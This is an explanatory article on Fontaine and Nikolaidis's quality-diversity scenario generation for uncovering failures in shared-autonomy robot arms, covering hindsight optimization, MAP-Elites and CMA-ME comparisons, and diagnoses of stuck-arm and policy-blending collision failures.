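# Stefanos Nikolaidis on quality-diversity scenario generation for finding failures in shared autonomy

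## Why search for failures when there are user studies

Quality-diversity scenario generation uses simulation to test robots that work with people. A program generates scenarios, each with an arrangement of objects and a simulated person's inputs, runs the robot's software on them, and keeps a varied collection of those that go badly. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, and Matthew Fontaine, then his doctoral student, first proposed the method in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020). The final version of the paper appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2021, and an article in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* followed in 2022.

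Their test case is shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. For example, a person might use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of several bottles on a table. The robot must work out from the joystick movements which bottle the person wants, and help at the same time.

People need the help because a joystick controls fewer directions of movement than a robot arm has. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) used the Kinova Mico, an arm sold as an assistive device. Its hand can move and turn in six ways, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between three modes. One obvious design is for an assistant to wait until it is confident of the user's goal before helping. When Javdani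 and colleagues had people use such an assistant to spear a bite of food from a plate, it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the time.

### How hindsight optimization infers the goal

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) designed an algorithm to let a robot help before it is sure of the user's goal. This algorithm, hindsight optimization, is the main one that Fontaine and Nikolaidis later tested.

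It treats the person's goal as a hidden variable and everything else, such as the position of the hand and the bottles, as known. Each bottle starts with a probability. To revise these probabilities the algorithm needs an assumption about how people steer, and the assumption is that a person heads for the goal at roughly the lowest cost, which in practice means roughly straight for it. Detours become exponentially less likely the more they cost. Suppose the hand is at position *x* and the person gives the input *u*. For someone who wants bottle *g*, that input adds some extra cost $W_g(x,u)$ compared with the best route, and the algorithm sets the likelihood of the input in proportion to $\exp(-W_g(x,u))$. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each bottle:

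$$p_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{p(g)\,\exp(-W_g(x,u))}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,\exp(-W_{g'}(x,u))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the bottles. Only the person's inputs count as evidence here. If the arm's own motion counted too, a lean towards one bottle would count as a sign that the person wanted it, and confidence in that bottle would rise for no reason.

Next the robot chooses a motion *a*. For each bottle it estimates $Q_g(x,a,u)$, the cost of making that motion now and then finishing the trip to *g* in the best way, and it looks for the motion that lowers the average over bottles, weighted by their probabilities:

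$$\sum_{g} p(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

An exact solution would have to account for everything the robot might still learn from later inputs, which no one can compute in reasonable time for continuous positions and motions. The method is named after its shortcut, which evaluates each goal as though the robot will know the true one at the next step. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the person keeps steering anyway, which gives the robot that information. The calculation is fast enough to run 50 times a second.

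In an example with invented numbers, two bottles, left and right, each stand 30 cm from the hand, in directions at right angles to each other, and each starts with a 0.5 probability of being the one the person wants. The person pushes the joystick mostly to the left. This push wastes 0.2 cm if they want the left bottle and 1 cm if they want the right one. The likelihoods are proportional to exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so the left bottle's probability rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.37), or 0.69. A second identical push raises it to 0.83, and a third to 0.92. If the third push instead goes mostly to the right, by the same amount, the probability falls back to 0.69.

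Now let the robot choose between two motions of 10 cm. Going forward between the bottles leaves 24 cm to either. Going straight for the left bottle leaves 20 cm to that one and about 32 cm to the other. Before the first push the averages are 24 cm and 26 cm, so the robot goes forward, which is useful whichever bottle the person wants. After the first push the second option averages 0.69 × 20 + 0.31 × 32, or 23.7 cm, and the robot turns left. (This ignores the small distance the hand has already moved.)

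The same person's goal is much harder to infer when the bottles are close together. If each push wastes 0.2 cm of motion for one bottle and 0.3 cm for the other, three steady pushes raise the probability assigned to the correct bottle only to 0.57.

### What the user study covered

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell tested the algorithm on nine men and one woman, who all had experience in robotics but no prior exposure to the system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood side by side in front of the robot in random order, and the arm always started from the same pose. Participants steered with two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, and pressed a button to close the hand. Each participant picked up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with a form of policy blending, which moves the robot by a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's own. The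 study recorded 60 grasps, 30 per method.

Hindsight optimization was faster than blending (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021). Participants still tended to say they preferred blending, though with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. One disliked that the robot "has a mind of its own". A simulation would not have revealed that reaction, which matters a lot for a device someone may have to live with.

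The 2017 extension added a harder task, in which the arm had to get the bite of food the user intended from a plate of three. Twenty-three able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 made 20 attempts each, spread over four ways of controlling the arm. On this task, hindsight optimization got the intended bite more often than blending did, and users preferred it.

These careful experiments show whether the assistance makes ordinary reaching quicker and easier, but they cover little else. In the grasping study the objects always stood in a row, so nobody reached for an object behind another one. When a grasp failed, which happened twice with each method, the experimenters discarded the data and had the participant repeat the trial. This rule is reasonable for comparing speeds, but it means all the timings come from successful trials.

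The study also found behaviour that the algorithm's model of people leaves out. Hindsight optimization assumes that users steer as if the robot were not helping. Some participants who liked it had learned to let the robot do most of the work and give only small corrections, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it. The study showed that users adapt, but with ten people and one layout it was far too small to show what happens when they adapt in other ways around other arrangements of objects.

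Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, uses an imaginary kitchen robot to show how a user study can miss a failure. In the study, the person steams vegetables and empties the boiling water into a nearby sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove without trouble. At home the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user is distracted and forgets to empty the pot. The robot lifts it, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of what its joints can bear and drops the boiling water. The accident requires both an unusual layout and an unusual lapse, and a study with a fixed kitchen and attentive volunteers is unlikely to include either.

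### What the authors claim about user studies

Fontaine and Nikolaidis still support testing on people. In the 2021 version they call real-world studies "essential in evaluating complex HRI systems" (HRI is human-robot interaction). They say simulation helps designers understand and tune an algorithm and decide what a study should look at, and the study's findings then inform further simulation. One way they mention to connect the two is to put real objects where the simulated failures occurred and see whether participants behave in ways that cause the same failures.

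In the first version, Fontaine and Nikolaidis were more critical of the people who run the studies. Researchers usually choose the test layouts and instructions for their own algorithm, and they may place the bottles far apart without noticing that this makes the robot's job easy. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wrote that better evaluation methods should reduce this bias. Automated search can do so only partly, because someone still decides how the simulated person behaves, how far the objects may move and what the program should vary. But researchers no longer choose the individual test cases, where the temptation to favor their own algorithm is greatest.

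In *Towards Automating the Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, a summary of his doctoral work, Fontaine (2022) expects evaluation through user studies alone to quickly become infeasible, because the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with their complexity. A study of 20 people would still be as informative about those people, but it would cover a shrinking share of the scenarios a more capable robot might encounter.

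### Why neither random sampling nor the worst case will do

A simulator can run far more trials than a laboratory, but still only a small fraction of the possible scenarios. Even Fontaine and Nikolaidis's simplest scenarios have nine variables: two coordinates for each of two objects and five sideways deviations in the simulated person's path. Testing every combination of ten values per variable would require a billion scenarios. Their computer simulated 10,000 in about 20 minutes, so a billion would take almost four years.

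An easier alternative is to write a model of a typical user, draw users and layouts at random, and simulate them. This gives a fair picture of the system's expected behavior and, if the user model is good, an estimate of how often the system fails, which a deliberate search for failures cannot provide. But random sampling can easily miss rare faults. If one scenario in 10,000 exposes a fault (the figure is invented), 1,000 random draws will miss it about nine times out of ten, and 10,000 draws will still miss it more than a third of the time.

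Nikolaidis also points out that placing several objects at random practically never produces scenes with the objects as close together or as far apart as possible. The average distance between them is nearly always close to the same middling value. Missing the closely spaced scenes is a serious loss for shared autonomy, because the goal is hardest to infer when objects are close together.

One could instead tell an optimiser to find the scenario in which the robot does worst. It will probably find one in which a person keeps pushing the joystick in the wrong direction. Such a scenario is easy to find but unlikely to happen, and the designer learns from it only that a robot cannot help someone who steadily misleads it.

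Fontaine and Nikolaidis ask more specific questions, such as how noisy a person's input can get before the algorithm breaks, and how far apart two objects must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants. These questions are about where failures begin, and a single worst case lies well beyond that point. Answering them requires the hardest scenario at each level of noise and each distance, including the noise levels at which the person steers almost perfectly. A failure with a nearly perfect user is much more interesting than a failure with a very poor one, because it points to a problem in the algorithm or the layout.

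Quality diversity covers the whole range of noise and distance in one run. A tester could get the same information by capping both at many different values and running a separate worst-case search for each combination. In *Towards Robust Human-Robot Interaction*, a seminar he gave at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2022, Nikolaidis described the goal as finding a diverse range of failures rather than a single global optimum.

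### Earlier automated tests

Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues generated tests for human-robot interaction automatically before Fontaine and Nikolaidis did. Their 2015 paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification*, borrowed a technique from the microchip industry, where engineers feed automatically generated inputs to a circuit design and track which parts of it the inputs exercise. They applied the technique to a robot that hands a person parts for assembling a table. The robot should let go of a part only if its sensors show that the person is holding it, has a hand in the right place and is looking at it.

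Their test generator combined human actions into random sequences, including some that made no sense as a handover. It also derived sequences from a formal model of how the handover should go, to reach situations that random sequences rarely produce. During each simulation, automatic monitors checked requirements, such as the rule that the gripper must not close when the person is too near. Another component recorded how much of the code and how many of the requirements the tests had covered, so engineers could write new tests for the parts not yet covered. In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Eder and Pipe (2016) went on to generate tests with software agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

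Unlike the newer proposal, this line of work has the advantage of checking a robot against written requirements, where any violation counts, however rare. The two approaches also define "coverage" differently. Araiza-Illan and colleagues use it mainly to mean the share of code and requirements that the tests have exercised. For Fontaine and Nikolaidis, it refers to the conditions the robot faces, such as the amount of noise in the person's input, and their search also looks for the scenario with the poorest performance under each set of conditions. The search needs no knowledge of the robot's code and uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones.

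They stress most that the earlier studies simulated human actions, whereas theirs searches over the surroundings and the person's behaviour together. If the stove were fixed beside the sink, a search over human lapses alone would miss the kitchen accident, because the robot would never have to stretch, however often the person forgot the pot.

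## How the search generates and sorts scenarios

A program can search over scenarios only if each one is represented as numbers. Fontaine and Nikolaidis represent a scenario as a pair of lists (θ, φ), where θ describes how the simulated person steers and φ gives the positions of the objects. One function turns φ into a table with bottles on it, and another turns θ into joystick commands. The robot's own software then responds as it would to a real table and a real user, and the search gets back a record of what happened.

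From this record the program computes a score and a few measures. The score comes from the assessment function *f*, which here is the number of seconds until the robot's hand reaches the right bottle. Slow runs therefore score high. The simulator stops after 10 seconds, so a robot that never arrives scores 10. The measures, written *b*, are the quantities along which the scenarios should vary, and a grid over them forms the archive. If the archive has *N* cells and cell *i* holds the scenario $(\theta_i,\phi_i)$, the search tries to make this sum as large as possible:

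$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta_i,\phi_i)$$

The QD-score adds up the scenario times across all cells, counting empty cells as zero. It grows when the search fills an empty cell or replaces a scenario with a slower one. Instead of time, a tester could score how close the robot comes to an obstacle, or could look for the scenarios in which the robot does best.

### The simulated person and the table

The bottles stand inside a 0.25 by 0.20 m rectangle within the arm's reach. The simulated person's path begins as a straight line from the robot's hand to the bottle they want, with five evenly spaced waypoints. The program then shifts each waypoint sideways by up to 0.05 m in either direction, and these five shifts, $d_1$ to $d_5$, make up θ.

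The simulated person steers the robot's hand towards the next waypoint, commanding a speed proportional to the hand's distance from it. The commanded speed jumps each time the hand passes a waypoint and falls as it nears the next one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this pattern because users in their pilot studies pushed hard to correct the robot's path and eased off once the robot took over.

This simulated person is very simple: they never change their mind about the bottle and, unlike some of Javdani's participants, never learn to let the robot do the work. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this one of many ways to simulate the inputs. It has the practical advantage that the same numbers always produce the same inputs, so the program simulates each scenario only once. If the inputs were partly random, the program would have to run each scenario several times and average the results.

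### The three measures

The distance between goals is the distance from the bottle the person wants, $g_H$, to the nearest other bottle, $g_N$:

$$b_1 = \lVert g_H - g_N \rVert$$

It runs from 0 to 0.32 m, the diagonal of the rectangle, and the archive divides this range into 25 equal intervals. (Real bottles cannot overlap, so the smallest distances have no practical meaning.)

Human variation combines the five sideways shifts:

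$$b_2 = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 + d_5^2}$$

Variation is calculated from the squares of the person's shifts to the left and right, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel out, and one large swerve counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same length. A person who steers straight for the bottle has a variation of 0, and the maximum is about 0.11 m. The search divides this range into 100 intervals.

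Estimated rationality is an attempt to read the same behaviour from the outside, by asking how well the person's commands fit someone who is heading for the bottle. Suppose the hand is at *x* and the person commands a movement *u*. The model assumes

$$P(u \mid x, g_H, \beta) \propto \exp\bigl(-\beta\,(\lVert u\rVert + \lVert x+u-g_H\rVert)\bigr)$$

The inner bracket is the length of the movement plus the distance remaining afterwards, and it is smallest when the person moves straight towards the bottle. When β = 0, every command is equally likely, and when β is very large, only direct commands are likely. (The equations printed in the paper have one minus sign too many, so this version follows the description in the text.) The program assigns probabilities to values of β from 0 to 1,000, updates them with Bayes' rule at the start and at each of the five waypoints, and records the most probable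 value at the end. The archive divides this range into 101 intervals. The search uses the estimate of β only to sort the scenarios, not to generate them.

Each archive uses two of the three measures, mainly because a two-dimensional grid is easy to read. The archive for distance and variation has 2,500 cells, and the one for distance and rationality has 2,525.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) to find the best solution at each point in a space of user-defined features. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's version, the best solution is the scenario that delays the robot longest.

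The algorithm begins with 100 scenarios, drawing their numbers uniformly at random from the allowed ranges. It simulates them and sorts them into the archive. To create each later scenario, it picks an elite at random and adds Gaussian noise to all its numbers, with a standard deviation of 1 cm for the bottle positions and 0.5 cm for the waypoint shifts. If the result falls outside the allowed ranges, the algorithm draws the noise again. It then simulates the new scenario, finds its cell, and adds it to the archive if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the cell's current elite, which it replaces.

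In an invented scenario, the two bottles stand 0.08 m apart and the waypoint shifts are 0.01, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.01 m. The squares of the shifts add up to 0.001, and the square root gives a variation of about 0.032 m. Each distance interval is 0.0128 m wide and each variation interval is 0.0011 m wide, so the scenario falls in the 7th distance interval and the 29th variation interval. If the robot needs 6.8 seconds, the algorithm replaces the cell's current elite if that elite took 6.1 seconds, but discards the new scenario if the elite took 7.4 seconds.

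Suppose the scenario stays and the algorithm later picks it as a starting point. The noise moves the bottles to 0.072 m apart and changes the shifts to 0.006, −0.018, 0.003, 0.015 and 0.009 m. The variation is now about 0.026 m, so the new scenario belongs in the 6th distance interval and the 24th variation interval. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new scenario there regardless of its score, and the parent keeps its own cell. The search can then start from the new scenario, which has closer bottles and a steadier user than its parent.

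The search picks each parent at random, with every occupied cell equally likely to be chosen, so a lone scenario at the edge of the archive produces as many offspring on average as one in the crowded middle.

### Comparison with random search and CMA-ES

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). Random search draws every scenario the way MAP-Elites draws its first 100. CMA-ES is an optimiser that searches for a single best solution, and engineers often use it to find inputs that make a control system fail. CMA-ES draws a batch of scenarios from a distribution, ranks them by score, then shifts the distribution's centre and adjusts its shape to favour scenarios like the best ones. In this comparison, the batch size started at 12 scenarios and doubled at each restart.

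Neither alternative keeps an archive, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted all the scenarios each algorithm had tried into the same grid afterwards. Each algorithm ran five trials of 10,000 scenarios on each of three set-ups. The table gives the average coverage and QD-score. The last column is the average time of an elite, which is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Measures | Algorithm | Coverage | QD-score | Average elite |
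|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Random search | 22.3% | 3,464 | 6.2 s |
| | CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | 7.3 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | 6.4 s |
| Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Random search | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| | CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |
| Distance and variation, 3 bottles | Random search | 41.9% | 7,586 | 7.2 s |
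| | CMA-ES | 34.5% | 7,265 | 8.4 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 57.4% | 11,204 | 7.8 s |

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score in all three set-ups (p < 0.001 in every comparison). Its QD-score was higher than that of CMA-ES because it filled more cells, even though the average CMA-ES elite took longer in all three. In the set-up using distance and variation with two bottles, CMA-ES filled about 970 cells and MAP-Elites about 1,575. If MAP-Elites had filled only 970 cells at its average of 7.1 seconds, its QD-score would have been about 6,900, below that of CMA-ES.

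CMA-ES concentrates on the parts of the grid where the robot is easy to delay, whereas MAP-Elites also fills cells where the robot usually does well, and those cells lower its average. We would therefore need a cell-by-cell comparison, rather than the totals, to tell whether CMA-ES found slower scenarios under the same conditions.

The comparison also favors MAP-Elites, because it is designed to increase the QD-score and the other two methods don't use the archive. Running a separate worst-case search for each cell would be a closer comparison, but 10,000 simulations across 2,500 cells allow only four per cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis cite earlier work on other problems in which variants of MAP-Elites beat separate CMA-ES searches with the same total number of evaluations.

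### Why even sampling gives uneven coverage

Random search samples every position and shift uniformly, but it leaves half the grid or more empty because many combinations of values produce a mid-range distance or variation and very few produce an extreme one. Two bottles are 0.32 m apart only if they stand in opposite corners of the rectangle. The chance that the distance between two randomly placed bottles falls in the farthest of the 25 intervals is below one in 100,000. About 9% of random pairs are more than 0.20 m apart, although such distances make up over a third of the range.

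The effect is much stronger for human variation, because a low value requires all five shifts to be small at once. The chance that five random shifts give a variation below 0.01 m is about one in 19,000, so a random search of 10,000 scenarios will probably include none of the nearly perfect users whose failures interest a designer most.

When rationality (β) is the measure, random scenarios cluster at low values, because a single waypoint off the straight path makes low values more likely. The measure also causes some trouble for MAP-Elites, because β has no natural maximum and elites accumulate at the archive's limit of 1,000.

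Distance and variation can be computed from θ and φ before any simulation, so a tester could choose a value for each and then draw a random scenario that has them. This simpler method, which the comparison does not include, would cover most of the grid without any search. It would not look for slow scenarios within a cell, and it would not work for rationality, which depends on where the robot's hand goes during the run. Still, MAP-Elites' advantage over random search on the distance and variation grid is partly due to random search being a rather naive way of sampling.

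### CMA-ME in the 2022 article

MAP-Elites adds noise of the same size everywhere, which is sometimes too large. If the simulated person in an elite steers perfectly, noise of 0.5 cm on each of five shifts typically gives the offspring a variation of about 1.1 cm, which puts it about ten columns away in the archive. The noise also has no preferred direction, so the algorithm is as likely to move back into a part of the archive full of slow scenarios as towards empty cells.

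Fontaine and Nikolaidis added a second quality-diversity algorithm, CMA-ME, in *Evaluating Human–Robot Interaction Algorithms in Shared Autonomy via Quality Diversity Scenario Generation* (2022). CMA-ME adapts both the direction and the size of its changes. They again tested hindsight optimization and linear policy blending, and reported that CMA-ME and MAP-Elites both search the space of scenarios more effectively than random sampling and optimization-based methods.

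Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced CMA-ME in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019). It runs several modified copies of CMA-ES that all add scenarios to one archive. In the variant they recommend, each copy ranks its batch by how much the scenarios improved the archive. Scenarios that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by score, followed by those that beat an existing elite, ordered by gain. A 9-second scenario that replaces a 4-second elite gains 5 seconds, so it influences the search more than a 9.5-second scenario that replaces a 9.2-second elite and gains only 0.3. The copy then shifts and stretches its sampling distribution towards the highest-ranked scenarios. If a whole batch leaves the archive unchanged, the copy restarts from a random elite with equal spread in every direction. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot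 Coordination* (2021) follows the same restart rule when using CMA-ME to generate surroundings for a robot and a person.

The 2019 paper compared CMA-ME with MAP-Elites on problems without robots. On a standard mathematical test function with 20 variables, Fontaine and colleagues found that this variant of CMA-ME filled 60% of the archive and MAP-Elites 40%. With 100 variables, the figures fell to 21% and 16%, because a measure that sums more variables bunches more tightly around its middle value. They also used both algorithms to find strategies for the card game *Hearthstone*, with 50,000 candidate strategies in each trial. CMA-ME filled 29% of the cells and MAP-Elites 21%, and CMA-ME's QD-score was about twice as high. It is hard to guess from these results how far such gains carry over to the shared autonomy task with two bottles and a joystick. That task has only nine variables, so the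 bunching is milder and CMA-ME has less of it to correct.

CMA-ME also has a weakness when searching for failures. Nikolaidis explains that all timeouts have the same score. Once CMA-ME has filled the cells in a region of timeouts, no further scenario there improves the archive, so the algorithm has no indication of which direction to search. A later algorithm, CMA-MAE, addresses this problem.

### What a cell of the archive shows

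When the archive is finished, Fontaine and Nikolaidis draw it as a heat map, with red cells for timeouts and blue ones for quick runs. Each cell contains only the worst scenario the search found for that combination of distance and noise, so its color doesn't show how likely the robot is to fail there, and the share of red cells is not a failure rate. If only one in a thousand of a cell's possible scenarios makes the robot fail, and the search finds it, the cell looks the same as if all thousand did.

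A cell also groups scenarios that differ in other ways. In the invented example, bottles 0.08 m apart could stand side by side or one behind the other. The robot may handle one arrangement easily and fail on the other, but the archive keeps only one scenario for both. Since no score can exceed 10, the first timeout to enter a cell stays there permanently, even if the search later finds a quite different kind of failure under the same conditions.

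Blue cells need the most caution because they may only mean that the search was not thorough enough there, whereas anyone can replay a red cell's scenario to see what went wrong. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) reran random search and MAP-Elites on the same task and got heat maps that matched the earlier ones. With the same number of simulations, however, their new methods found failures where MAP-Elites had found none, in scenarios where the person steers almost perfectly and the bottles stand far apart.

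## Which failures the search found, and what caused them

A red cell in the archive shows only that the robot ran out of time, which either the algorithm or the simulator could have caused. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore replayed elites from different parts of the MAP-Elites archives and watched what the arm did. When the bottles were far apart and the simulated person steered almost perfectly, the arm did its job efficiently. Only some of the timeouts were predictable.

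### Stopping at the wrong bottle

When the simulated person strays far from the straight path, the robot may go to the wrong bottle. Hindsight optimization counts a swerve towards the other bottle as evidence that the person wants that bottle, and if the bottles are close together, a smaller swerve is enough to cause the error. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed one such failure with the sideways shifts set to zero. The robot then reached the right bottle, so the shifts had caused the failure.

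Surprisingly, the robot also timed out with almost no noise. In one of these scenarios, one bottle stood closely behind the other as seen from the robot, and the person wanted the one at the back. The robot's hand had to pass the front bottle to reach it, but stopped when it got there. The grasping study could not have shown this failure because its objects were in a row.

In both kinds of failure, the robot stayed at the wrong bottle while the simulated person kept steering towards the right one. The algorithm revises its probabilities with every input, so it should recover from a wrong first guess. Fontaine and Nikolaidis read the published code to find out why it didn't, and traced the problem to the combination of the cost function and the person's weak inputs.

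### The cost function

The code charges a cost for every moment the hand has not yet reached the goal. Far from the bottle this cost is constant, and within a threshold distance δ it shrinks in proportion to the distance *d* that remains. Leaving out a constant factor, the cost per moment is

$$c(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > \delta \\ d/\delta & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The sloping part is meant to help the user line up the hand with the object at the end of the reach. But it also gives a bottle a much lower cost than the others as soon as the hand comes near it, so the probability concentrates on that bottle, whether the hand is there on purpose, by mistake or in passing.

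A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The threshold is 10 cm, the hand is 4 cm from the front bottle and 16 cm from the back one, and each bottle starts with a probability of 0.5. The person barely pushes the joystick for a moment. That moment has a cost of 1 if the person wants the back bottle, but only 0.4 if they want the front one. The likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1) = 0.37 for the back bottle and exp(−0.4) = 0.67 for the front, so the probability of the front bottle rises to 0.65. After five such moments it is 0.95. If the cost were constant everywhere, it would be the same for both bottles and the probabilities would not change.

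A person who relaxes while the robot carries the hand past the front bottle produces the same evidence as a person who wants to stop there. The users in the pilot studies did relax.

### Two commands that cancel

Overconfidence alone would not hold the arm in place if the person's input could always move it. When the code chooses a motion, it weighs the expected remaining cost against a penalty for disagreeing with the person's input. After a simplification in the mathematics, this amounts to adding two velocities:

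$$u_R = u_A + u_H$$

Here $u_A$ is the assistance, which points towards the bottles, weighted by their probabilities, and $u_H$ is the motion the person's joystick would produce without help. If the robot assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong bottle, $u_A$ points towards that bottle and can cancel a $u_H$ that points the other way.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hand has moved slightly past the point for grasping the front bottle. The assistance pulls it back at 3 cm per second. The simulated person's next waypoint is 3 cm further on, and they command 1 cm per second for each centimetre of distance, so they push forwards at 3 cm per second. The two velocities cancel, so the hand doesn't move. The distance to the waypoint and the command therefore stay the same, and the arm stands still until the 10 seconds are over. The steady push also does little to correct the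 probabilities, because this close to the front bottle, almost any input carries a near-zero penalty for someone who wants that bottle.

If the person instead pushes the joystick all the way, commanding, say, 8 cm per second, the hand moves forward at 5 cm per second and gets away.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested both parts of this diagnosis. When they removed the linear part of the cost function, the robot reached the right bottle in both examples, the noisy one and the one with the bottles in a column. When they kept the cost function unchanged but had the simulated user push at full strength towards the right bottle, the robot came free. They conclude that a real user could always reach the goal eventually, but would have to "fight" the robot to get there.

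These checks are good evidence about the cause, since changing either factor was enough to remove the failure. They also support one of the reasons Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave for choosing this algorithm, which is that hindsight optimization couples inference and planning so closely that testing each part separately would not reveal how the whole performs. A test of the inference with full-strength inputs, or of the motion with the right goal already known, could easily have missed the stuck arm. But removing the failure in two examples doesn't show that every red cell in the archive has the same cause.

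### Proposed repairs

Removing the linear cost altogether would also remove the help with lining up the hand. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making the threshold proportional to the distance between the objects instead of fixed. In the example above, the bottles are 12 cm apart, so a threshold of a quarter of that distance would be 3 cm. The hand, at 4 cm, would still be in the constant part of both costs, and a moment of weak input would not favour either bottle.

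They also mention a penalty for overconfidence based on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. The entropy is 1 bit when two bottles have a probability of 0.5 each, but only about 0.29 bits when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Adding this penalty to the cost function would discourage motions that leave the robot almost certain of one goal.

Another suggestion is for the robot to allow for people changing their minds. If it assumed a 2% chance of a switch at every step (an invented figure), the back bottle could never start a step with a probability below 0.02. Without this minimum, its probability can fall to one in a million, and the person then needs many more clear pushes to raise it again.

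Of these, only the scaled threshold addresses the cost function that caused the problem. The entropy penalty and the floor both limit how confident the robot can become, which would presumably make it slower to help when its first guess was right. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left open how people would perform with this more cautious assistance and whether they would like it, which only a study with people can settle.

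### Linear policy blending and the obstacle

The same search can compare two algorithms. For the second one, Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose linear policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), describe with the formula

$$u_R = (1-\alpha)\,u_H + \alpha\,u_A$$

The weight α grows with the robot's confidence in its guess about the goal. In an "aggressive" version, the robot takes over completely (α = 1) once its confidence reaches 0.4. In a "timid" version, α rises from 0 to 0.6 as confidence goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and then stays at 0.6, so the person always keeps at least 40% of the command.

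The new test had one bottle and one obstacle, so there was no goal to infer and confidence was always 1. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that aggressive blending and hindsight optimization are identical in that case. They tested timid blending with α = 0.6.

The obstacle always stood between the robot and the bottle. The search moved both objects sideways and varied the simulated person's path as before. The software treated the obstacle as a sphere and planned the shortest way around it. The simulated person's path also went around the sphere before the program added noise, so a perfect user would never steer into it. A run ended when the hand reached the bottle or hit the obstacle, or after 15 seconds.

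The archive's measures were human variation, the sideways distance between the objects, and whether the hand had hit the obstacle. The last is a yes-or-no measure that splits the archive in half, so an algorithm that never causes a collision can fill at most 50% of it.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis generated 20,000 scenarios with one run of MAP-Elites to test the two algorithms. Coverage was 69% for policy blending and 47% for hindsight optimization. Higher coverage is worse for the algorithm here. At least 19 of blending's 69 percentage points must come from the collision half, so the search found collisions under at least 38% of the combinations of distance and noise. The collision half was nearly empty for hindsight optimization.

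Some collisions under blending happened with an almost perfect user. The user steered round one side of the obstacle, the robot's command went round the other, and the average of the two led into it. When the bottle stood far enough to one side of the obstacle, the robot could take a nearly straight path, and only very noisy inputs led to a collision.

The choice of weight may do little to prevent a collision, as an invented example shows. An obstacle blocks every direction within 20 degrees of straight ahead. The person steers 30 degrees to the left and the robot 30 degrees to the right, both at 10 cm per second. Each command would move the hand forwards at 8.7 cm per second and sideways at 5 cm per second, but the sideways motions are in opposite directions. With the robot's weight α at 0.6, they combine to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 cm per second to the right. The hand therefore heads about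 7 degrees right of centre, towards the obstacle. If both keep steering this way, every weight between about 0.19 and 0.81 leads to a collision.

Trautman (2015) had predicted this from theory in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, with wheelchairs and other vehicles among people in mind. If the two weights are similar, the averaged path can be unsafe. If the robot's weight is much larger, the robot overrides a safe choice by the user, and if the user's is much larger, the user gets no real help. Trautman argues that this happens because blending considers only the path the robot rates best. A robot that considered all the good paths could pick the safe one closest to what the user is doing. Trautman proved that blending is in general not the best choice when there are several good paths, but did no experiments. The simulated collisions are empirical evidence of the problem,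 though only for a robot arm and a single spherical obstacle.

### How much the comparison shows

Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few collisions under hindsight optimization to the simulator, which occasionally lagged in sending velocity commands to the arm. They explain that the algorithm uses the person's inputs only as evidence about the goal, and that the robot's policy alone determines the motion.

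This seems to conflict with their diagnosis of the stuck arm, where the final command was the sum of the assistance and the person's input, and they do not reconcile the two accounts. The difference matters because adding two velocities gives the same direction as averaging them with equal weights. A version of hindsight optimization that added the person's command could therefore steer into the obstacle for the same reason blending does.

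If the robot's policy alone sets the motion and there is only one bottle to go to, the robot is in effect working by itself. The comparison is then between a robot that ignores the joystick, and so cannot be affected by noisy steering, and one that gives the joystick 40% of the command. This fairly demonstrates a danger in blending, but it is weak evidence that hindsight optimization handles obstacles well when it actually shares control with a person.

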